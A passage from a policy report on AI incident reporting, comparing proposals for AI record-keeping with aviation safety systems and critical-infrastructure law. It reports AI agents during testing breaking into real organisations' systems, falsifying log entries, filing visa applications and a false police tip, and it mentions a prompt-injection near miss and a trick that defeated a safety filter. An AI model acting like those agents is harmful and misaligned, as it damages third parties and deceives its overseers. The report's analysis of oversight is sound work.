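OpenAI acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff gave further details in August at Black Hat, a security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI and METR published separate reports. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists a section on the attack against OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR did not examine that attack, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

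OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the terms of the engagement. Citing intellectual property, it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

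California officials believed the breach did not clearly meet the state's reporting threshold, though the state later sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which was not satisfied with the company's account.

The European Commission has since widened its inquiries. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are wrong, the Commission could investigate the questions that METR's agreement excluded, including whether the safeguards were adequate.

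### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Two days after OpenAI's first post, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents within a day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 transcripts. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected its breach without OpenAI's help, but these organisations might never have learned of theirs if Anthropic had not kept and searched its transcripts.

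SecurityWeek reports that the search had missed a batch of records containing a fourth break-in, and that Anthropic found the batch in August while compiling material METR had requested for its own investigation of the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's Claude model reviewed those. The review found no other case of similar or worse severity.

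A few weeks later, Anthropic found the visa applications and the police tip. It considers them much less severe than the break-ins, so the September statement may have been accurate. But it is unclear whether the big search missed these events or found them but ranked them too low to mention.

### Four dates for each event

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the events into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who dated one visa application to May and 19 to August. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the dates for the police tip.

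| | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found it | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Before 23 July | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
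| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after the model sent it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and Anthropic then took a week or two to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have shortened that week or two, but only better monitoring or an earlier search of the logs could have helped Anthropic discover the tip sooner.

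The recipient's records helped establish what happened in this case too. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing practice tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. After Anthropic called, the police found the submission in the tip website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police could confirm that no detective had acted on it.

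Anthropic did not name the organisations involved. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked it not to. It limited the detail about each case for the same reason. The White House task force, quoted by Curi and colleagues, demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The police and the State Department official then supplied much of the detail missing from Anthropic's report, including that the sensitive form was a visa application and that there had been 20 of them.

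### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On the day Anthropic published its report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals bear on incident records because at least one involved communication with METR.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and gave no further details.

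Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

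The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that lets outsiders see its logs has a legitimate interest in controlling what information they take away, and an employee who ignored those controls could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too helpful to an investigator. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it, and OpenAI has not explained either. This uncertainty could affect later investigations, because METR relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company had assembled the data, and staff who are unsure what they may say have good reason to say less.

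### Which protections the records had

The table applies the five parts of protected status to each case. "In practice" means the company acted without a clear legal duty to do so.

| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's break-ins | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | In practice, with gaps | In practice; first search missed a batch | In practice | In practice, at Anthropic and on the tip website |
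| Duty to report | No clear duty in California; OpenAI notified the EU | No clear US duty; Anthropic told those it could reach | Missing at the time; the White House demanded reports afterwards | Missing at the time; the White House demanded reports afterwards |
| Limits on disclosure and legal use | EU confidentiality for OpenAI's filing; no US shield from use in court | No US shield from use in court | No US shield; Anthropic withheld names by choice | No US shield; Anthropic withheld names by choice |
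| Securing records | Weak: agents falsified some entries and may have been able to alter others | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access for public benefit | Partial: company reports and METR's redacted report | Partial: company reports, with METR investigating | Partial: company summary, plus details from an official | Partial: company summary, plus a police statement |

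## The case for confidential reports to a public safety body

Supporters of confidential reporting want developers to routinely report failures to a public safety body. They argue that people describe failures more candidly when the recipient cannot punish them, and that a body with reports from every company can spot patterns no single company could see.

Their main example comes from aviation. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken confidential reports from US pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. An AI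 developer that fixes a fault without disclosing it likewise leaves its competitors unwarned.

The argument about candour also comes from safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" to AI. It also takes up the "just culture" of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, in which staff can safely report what went wrong to the people able to fix it. Dekker argues that an organisation afraid of blame spends its money on legal protection instead of repairs.

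### Who wants it, and in what form

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a national AI Incident Reporting Hub that Congress would create and NIST would probably run. Reporting would be voluntary and open to developers, researchers, whistleblowers and members of the public. The form would invite a lot of detail but require very little, and people filing reports could choose to share their names with only the hub's staff. The proposal puts the cost at $10–25 million a year.

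Besides keeping reports confidential, the hub could give contributors earlier or fuller access to what others had reported if they let it share redacted versions of their own reports. Robusto restated the plan in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and argued that companies would be more willing to report to NIST because it has no regulatory power. ARI (2026) now wants more than a voluntary hub. Its August 2026 blueprint calls for minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent checks on compliance and federal visibility into frontier development.

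GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, starts from mandatory reporting and adds legal protection to it. Four of its seven recommendations would close gaps in the present laws, on near misses, incidents during development and internal use, tracing agents and preserving data. The other three would have lawmakers:

- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
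- pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Of the seven recommendations, only the safe harbour directly addresses candour, and GovAI wants to pilot it first. The other six would still be worth having if the pilot failed.

Supporters disagree about whether reporting should be mandatory. A voluntary hub depends on companies wanting to report, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the US needs stronger information-sharing requirements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) favours incentives, such as liability protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for firms that disclose near misses. It also calls for governments to support independent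 incident databases, so that others can check industry reports against other evidence.

### One near miss through the aviation system

In 2023, the official charts used by pilots and controllers showed turns in opposite directions at Gipper, a navigation beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while they wait. In a hypothetical case based on that error, a controller tells a captain to hold at Gipper, the captain turns the way the pilots' chart shows, and the controller has to move another aircraft out of the way. Nobody is hurt, but the captain worries that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, will treat the turn as a violation.

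The captain sends a report to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence. The FAA started the reporting programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA, because it concluded that a third party could protect reporters' anonymity and would therefore receive more information. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for any report, and NASA will not release one to it.

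Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are pilots, retired controllers or mechanics, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. One of them may phone the captain to ask what the chart showed. The captain's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It then deletes any other details that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report after the analysis is complete.

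If the analysts see a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. In the real Gipper case, an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be correct by 5 October 2023. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because ASRS has no authority over anyone. ASRS has still sent more than 8,150 alerts, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

The analysts also choose some reports to code fully and add to a public database. Airlines, journalists and accident investigators can search it, so the captain's account could help someone studying chart errors who has never heard of Gipper.

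The captain still has the FAA to worry about, since the controller may have reported the turn separately. Filing with NASA does not stop the FAA from acting on what it learns elsewhere, and it may still record a violation. But it will not fine the captain or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
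- The FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The captain can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the captain learned or should have learned of it.

Accidents and crimes fall outside both the waiver and the promise of confidentiality. If the two aircraft had collided, NASA would have passed the report to accident investigators and the FAA with the captain's name still on it. Some AI proposals would give companies much more protection than ASRS gives pilots. Representative Moran's bill, for example, would keep a developer's report out of court even if the event had injured people.

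### The layers around ASRS

ASRS covers less serious incidents and relies on voluntary reports. Other arrangements cover accidents, recordings and routine flight data.

The law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate civil aviation accidents, whether or not the airline wants it to. The board can compel evidence, but it cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, who work under the board's direction. The board then publishes a probable cause and its recommendations, and a separate law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. METR had none of this legal authority when it examined OpenAI's transcripts, and had to negotiate which questions it could ask.

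The cockpit voice recorder would have captured the captain and first officer reading the chart aloud, along with anything else they said. Because these recordings are personal, federal law forbids the NTSB to release the audio. The board decides which parts of the transcript are relevant to the accident and can publish those. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI decided how much of its agents' reasoning METR could quote. Aviation has also had trouble preserving recordings. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the recorder recorded over the audio investigators wanted because it held only two hours and nobody switched it off in time.

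A third layer is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Airlines contribute recorder data from ordinary flights and safety reports from their staff. The nonprofit MITRE pools this material for the FAA under agreements that restrict it to safety work. An analyst might notice that crews from several airlines keep turning the wrong way at Gipper, even if none of them thought it worth reporting. An airline can also compare its rate of some problem with the industry's without seeing a named competitor's data.

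This layer may suit AI better than ASRS does because it does not depend on anyone admitting a mistake. AI developers already log much of what their agents do, and Anthropic has searched its transcripts for break-ins. If several developers ran the same search for agents that split orders to avoid a spending limit, and pooled the counts, they could find out whether the problem was limited to one company or common to all of them. The pool would have few contributors, though, and if there were only two, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

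| Layer in US aviation | What it covers | Who controls the information | Nearest AI arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Hazards and near misses that people report voluntarily | NASA, which removes names | Voluntary federal reporting channels, with no waiver in law |
| Accident investigation | Accidents | NTSB, under its own legal powers | METR's investigation, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
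| Cockpit voice recordings | What the crew said | NTSB, which publishes only relevant parts of the transcript | Logs of agents' reasoning, which developers publish as they choose |
| ASIAS | Routine flight data and staff reports from many airlines | MITRE, under agreements with the airlines | Developers' agreement to share information about flaws and threats |

Europe has gone furthest in both requiring reports and protecting the people who make them. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, a captain at a European airline has 72 hours to report an event that created a significant safety risk, and the airline then has 72 hours to pass the report to the authorities. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only from the report, though national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for reporting. These protections do not cover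 wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites this regulation as an example of mandatory reporting combined with non-punitive treatment. GovAI's mix of mandatory reports and safe harbours is closer to this regulation than to ASRS.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents but gives them much less protection than aviation rules do. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis compared the two systems' rules on reporting and investigation in a 2026 article. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on that comparison and names the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, as examples of separate investigators. The AI Office, which receives developers' reports, is part of the European Commission, which can fine those developers. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*,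 a guide by the law firm act legal, the Commission makes clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers companies some reassurance, but a report can still lead to an enforcement case.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits much of the industry's progress to shared records of accidents and incidents. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the fall is due to confidential reporting.

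### A near miss through an AI equivalent

Suppose Congress had created the hub at NIST and modelled it closely on ASRS. The medical supplier's agent splits an order in March, and the wholesaler's clerk cancels the duplicates and then files a report.

The analyst's first difficulty is that the clerk doesn't know why the duplicate orders were placed, and may not even know that an AI agent placed them. The captain at Gipper could explain the turn in a phone call. Here, the clerk knows about the duplicates, the supplier knows about the spending limit, and the developer may have the log containing the agent's reasoning. The analyst would have to ask each of them, and each could refuse, because a voluntary hub cannot demand records.

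Suppose the developer's engineer also files a report, with an extract from the log and a note that a tester saw the same behaviour before release. The analyst removes the names, finds two similar reports about other companies' agents, and sends every developer a short alert that purchasing agents may split orders to get round a per-order limit, with a recommendation to add a check on the running total. Any developer could test for this quickly. If the alert had arrived before the April overspending, the supplier would probably have kept its money, and other developers' customers might have kept theirs.

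That is a large benefit from two short reports. But the developer would want to know what it got in return, and that part of the ASRS model is harder to copy.

The FAA can make pilots a valuable promise because it controls the penalties they fear most. NIST has no penalties to waive, and it cannot bind the state attorneys general, European regulators or supplier that might take action against the developer. Congress could restrict American regulators and courts, as Moran's bill would, but a foreign regulator could still act. ASRS also gives a much clearer assurance than the hub proposal that reports will be kept from enforcers, because NASA refuses to give the FAA any ordinary report. Croxton and colleagues would let hub staff share relevant incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution against organisations that came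 forward.

The FAA's conditions would also fit the case badly. If a tester had already described the problem and the repair was late, a regulator could reasonably decide that the developer's breach was not inadvertent. The company would then lose its waiver for admitting what other developers could learn most from. A careful pilot can meet the requirement of a clean record for five years, but a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks might use up its one waiver in the first month.

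NASA can destroy the captain's report because its analysts have already coded the useful part, a few paragraphs of narrative. An AI safety body that destroyed its logs could not go back to them when a later case suggested a different cause. But if it keeps the logs, it holds material that identifies the developer and that outsiders may try to obtain. Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts, whose concerns included data leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure. Aviation avoids this conflict by splitting the work between NASA, which discards its reports, and the NTSB, which preserves the evidence from accidents.

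The clerk could in principle use the voluntary channels that NIST, NSA and CISA announced in October, but having a channel is only a start. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an official channel, whether it covers near misses, and whether officials have published records of handling specific AI incidents. NASA similarly publishes the replies to its alerts, so a pilot can see that somebody repainted the taxiway or corrected the chart.

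### Where the comparison with aviation fails

ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). With so many reports, it is hard to identify the pilot in any one of them. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking a software platform would have identified OpenAI immediately.

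Far more businesses use AI agents than develop them, so a safety body could hide the medical supplier's name quite well. It usually could not hide the developer's name without leaving out the model's, which other users of that model would need to know. Aviation reports can identify aircraft manufacturers in the same way. NASA removes the names of people and companies from its reports, but its staff have compiled reports on specific system failures in the Boeing 737 at the FAA's request. An AI body could likewise name the model while protecting the people and customers involved. This would tell the public more but give the developer less reason to take part.

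The reporters also differ, because ASRS protects individuals who could lose their licence and livelihood, while a frontier developer also has investors and competitors to consider. Waiving fines will not stop a rival from using a disclosed weakness in its marketing. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies is a closer model than ASRS. A firm that promptly reports its own violation and makes a repair the FAA accepts can usually avoid a civil penalty. This is similar to GovAI's pairing of safe harbours with mandatory plans to fix failures.

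Employees of AI companies may also fear their own managers, and a regulator's waiver does little to help an engineer who is fired for reporting. Croxton and colleagues would therefore add protection against retaliation, and the European aviation regulation already restricts what employers may do to staff who report. AI companies could also send the safety body copies of reports from their internal systems, as the FAA allows aviation organisations to do with NASA. But good reporting by front-line staff cannot make up for bad decisions by senior managers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* cites Boeing as a warning, because the company's culture led to irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs despite the wider industry's emphasis on safety.

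Aviation reports are also easier to compare than AI reports. Two crews who turn the wrong way at Gipper have the same chart and similar training, and may be flying the same type of aircraft. NASA's analysts code the events with one published taxonomy. Hospitals, warehouses and banks all use AI systems, and the people who record the failures have not agreed on categories. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that two of the main public databases use different definitions and reporting mechanisms. Croxton and colleagues propose starting with the OECD's definitions and having NIST develop a taxonomy as reports come in.

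A shared vocabulary would help, but it would not show whether a failure in one agent predicts failures in others. Pustozerova and colleagues list this as an open research question, and the value of an alert depends on the answer. The advice to check a running total would probably be useful whichever model the agent used, but a warning about one model's odd response to a particular phrase might be useless within months, once the developer had replaced the model. An airliner type can stay in service for decades, so its operators have much longer to benefit from each lesson.

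Evaluation results fit the confidential reporting model worst. When the medical supplier's agent broke its spending limit in simulated tasks, there was no near miss for a witness to describe. The closest thing in aviation is certification, in which a manufacturer must show the FAA that a new aircraft meets safety standards before it carries passengers. The FAA sees those results because it can refuse to approve the aircraft. The aviation comparison therefore suggests sending evaluation results to a regulator with power over release, which is almost the opposite of sending a near-miss report to NASA.

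The hub would accept some of these results anyway, because its definition of a hazard includes dangerous capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone. Suppose a developer reported in confidence that its next model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A body that had to conceal the developer's name could not stop the release or alert anyone who could. Croxton and colleagues would let staff follow up credible threats and inform the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. That exception seems necessary, but it would give developers less reason to volunteer the results that the government most needs to see.

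## The case for protecting the records as critical infrastructure or state secrets

A test result showing how a model could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in the wrong hands, even if nobody did anything wrong to produce it. People who see AI records mainly as a security issue want the government to control who reads such results. US law already has two ways to do that, one for information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and one for state secrets.

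### What it means to designate a sector

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which Congress passed a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so important that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents have since sorted this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services and information technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

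Each sector has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The lead agency assesses risks across the sector, passes on warnings and works with companies on security plans. The role gives it little power to issue orders, so it depends on companies' cooperation. A 2023 government audit found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for checking whether its efforts worked.

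CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has proposed a test for adding sectors. Under the framework in CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* (2021), a candidate should meet four criteria:

- Its assets, systems or networks perform common functions, so they form a coherent sector.
- Disrupting them would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
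- The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The President makes the decision. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives the President 180 days to review a recommendation from the Secretary of Homeland Security and requires a report to Congress explaining the outcome.

Two candidates have already failed to become critical infrastructure sectors. In the same 2021 report, CISA saw an opportunity to designate space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological research), subject to further review. Space seemed to have a good case, since adversaries had attacked space systems and other sectors relied on them. But President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The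 space industry is still asking for designation, and Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the industry's information-sharing body would accept no delay in securing its supply chains.

### The proposal to designate AI

In August 2026, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argued for treating AI as a critical infrastructure sector in *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation. They define the sector as everything whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems, including developers and their models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

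Proponents base their argument on CISA's criteria. Other sectors already rely on AI, and most of them use models from the same few companies, so one compromised model could cause failures in many places at once. Proponents also think the two objections that defeated earlier candidates don't apply to AI. Space already had regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. AI also has vulnerabilities with no close parallel in other sectors, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights.

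One example is a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The code did nothing, but only because the attacker had made a syntax error. A company acting alone could fix its own product, but it would have no duty to warn other companies that their assistants might be vulnerable to the same attack.

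*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) independently supports the premise that the country increasingly depends on AI. It describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks faster than anyone is building safeguards. AI in turn depends on power, water and communications, so a failure can spread in either direction.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to name a lead agency, identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, and have intelligence agencies assess threats and share what they can with industry. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would also bring AI companies under CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that companies in a designated sector can get free security tools, help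 responding to incidents, and tailored threat intelligence.

The administration has not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, argued against the idea before the proposal came out. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports his view that data centres and communications networks are probably critical, while AI is a capability derived from them. Andersen also said that CISA was moving away from labelling whole industries and towards protecting the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm. This approach makes a seventeenth sector less likely, though it could still lead CISA to protect particular AI facilities.

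The government could also act without creating a new sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, a programme the government launched in July, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, but he also expects agencies to fight over who leads. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) describes a bill that would instead update the plans for existing sectors.

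### Why designation would not protect an incident log

Designation covers a sector's systems and assets. Kelly and Maksimov count evaluation systems among those assets, so a lead agency might help a developer keep hackers out of its testing environment. But even if the President designated AI, developers could still delete their logs on schedule, and a court could still order the medical supplier's developer to hand over the engineer's after-action report. ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar complaint that the federal government tends to call things critical without building the means to protect them.

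Separate laws protect the records. The main one is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which Congress passed so that companies would tell the government about their weaknesses without fear of making them public. Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent learns that the same order-splitting could let an agent drain a hospital network's emergency budget, and decides to tell CISA.

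1. **The developer submits the information voluntarily.** The Act gives no protection to anything an agency has used its legal powers to obtain.
2. **The information has to qualify.** It must not normally be public, and it must concern the security of critical infrastructure, such as an attack, a weakness or a past failure connected with one. The hospital risk might qualify. The $18,000 of surgical gloves probably would not, because no vital system was in danger.
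3. **The developer marks it.** A written submission needs a statement that the company expects protection under the Act. If the developer describes the problem by phone, it must follow up with a written statement.
4. **CISA checks and labels it.** Once officials accept the submission as protected critical infrastructure information, they may share it only with trained people who need it for infrastructure security work.
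5. **The legal limits apply.** The information is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local public records laws. If the developer submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the developer's written consent. The developer also keeps any trade secret rights in it.
6. **Leaks carry penalties.** A federal employee who knowingly discloses the information without authority can face dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison.

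Officials can still use the information to investigate or prosecute a crime, and can give it to Congress. The Act also doesn't stop anyone from obtaining the same facts by other lawful means. If the hospital network sued, it could not use CISA's copy, but it could ask the court for the developer's original log. A California appeals court made a similar distinction in 2009, when Santa Clara County tried to withhold its electronic maps from the public because it had submitted them under the Act. The court held that the protection applied to those who received information from the federal government, and did not cover the county's own copy.

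The Act protects disclosures to the government but does very little about the underlying records. It sets no period for keeping logs and lets companies decide what to send. It uses the general definition of critical infrastructure from 2001 rather than the list of sectors, so an AI developer whose model runs part of a power grid may already be able to use it. Designation would mainly remove doubt about whether other AI failures qualify.

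### CIRCIA's reporting duties and protections

The 2002 Act relies on voluntary reporting, but Congress added a duty to report in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying it. Poireault cites an estimate that the draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

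The draft would also make organisations keep records related to a reported incident, including logs, communications and technical evidence, for two years. That is more than the state AI laws require. But like the EU's code, it would not preserve logs that a company deleted before anyone noticed a problem.

Under CIRCIA, the reports companies file are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions unless the company waives the protection. Representative Moran's AI bill offers AI developers similar protection in return for reporting. A security executive quoted by Poireault points out that CIRCIA's protection does not cover the underlying incident or anything a company hands over under subpoena. A company that stays silent and then receives a subpoena is therefore worse off than one that reported on time.

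CIRCIA fits AI records badly in one respect, because it puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the cyber incident, which in the Hugging Face breach was Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report its agents' attack on its own infrastructure, but not their attack on Hugging Face's, even though only OpenAI had the transcripts explaining it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and an alarming evaluation result would not count as cyber incidents, because neither involves compromised systems.

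It is also unclear how much designation would change. The draft covers large organisations in any of the 16 existing sectors, and the Congressional Research Service notes that organisations would have to work out for themselves which sector they belong to. The information technology sector includes software developers, so the biggest AI companies may be covered even without designation.

None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. In *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026), the National Cyber Director says officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements.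 For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily and claim protection under the 2002 Act.

### An incident regime built for national security

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, proposed a much stronger system in his 2025 paper *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. A developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training break into a realistic computer system. The evidence might be an experiment in which people with the model did no better than people without it.

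An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If someone with no security training used the model to attack an electricity substation, the claim would be false and the developer would have to report the attack. Ortega prefers this definition to asking whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, because staff on call at night may have no expertise in water systems or power grids. With a written case, they can compare the event with claims that experts have already worked through.

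The definition also covers warning signs, as nuclear regulation does. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary containment structure had been out of service for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the structure would have helped contain radiation if one had happened.

After discovering an incident, a developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could also demand the evidence it needed to find the cause, including documents and access to the model. It could then order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

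Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid staff. The developer alerts the agency within six hours, and the agency warns the grid operator and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later, investigators go through the complete record of the attacker's requests, including the model's chain of thought, and find the trick that defeated its safety filter. The agency turns the trick into a set of test questions that all developers must use before release.

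Unlike METR, this agency would have had legal authority to examine OpenAI's transcripts and safeguards. But Ortega acknowledges that developers would be tempted to make as few claims as possible, since every claim creates something to report, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also covers only models that are already publicly available, so it would have excluded the internal research model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face.

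The proposal would also exclude the medical supplier's overspending, and Ortega intends to leave out ordinary failures like that. It would mainly give a security agency the power to obtain evidence and act on it. Whether anyone else may see the evidence is a separate decision.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings are dangerous because they are accurate, such as red-team reports that would help an attacker. In nuclear weapons evaluations, even the test questions can be sensitive. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which is secret.

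For this reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced one result of this work, a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. Other developers could build a similar filter without learning any secrets. Outsiders benefit from this work, but they largely can't check the 96% figure themselves.

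The cryptography findings of late 2026 show both ways of handling a dangerous result. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, reporting results found by one of its models. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices. The group expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards.

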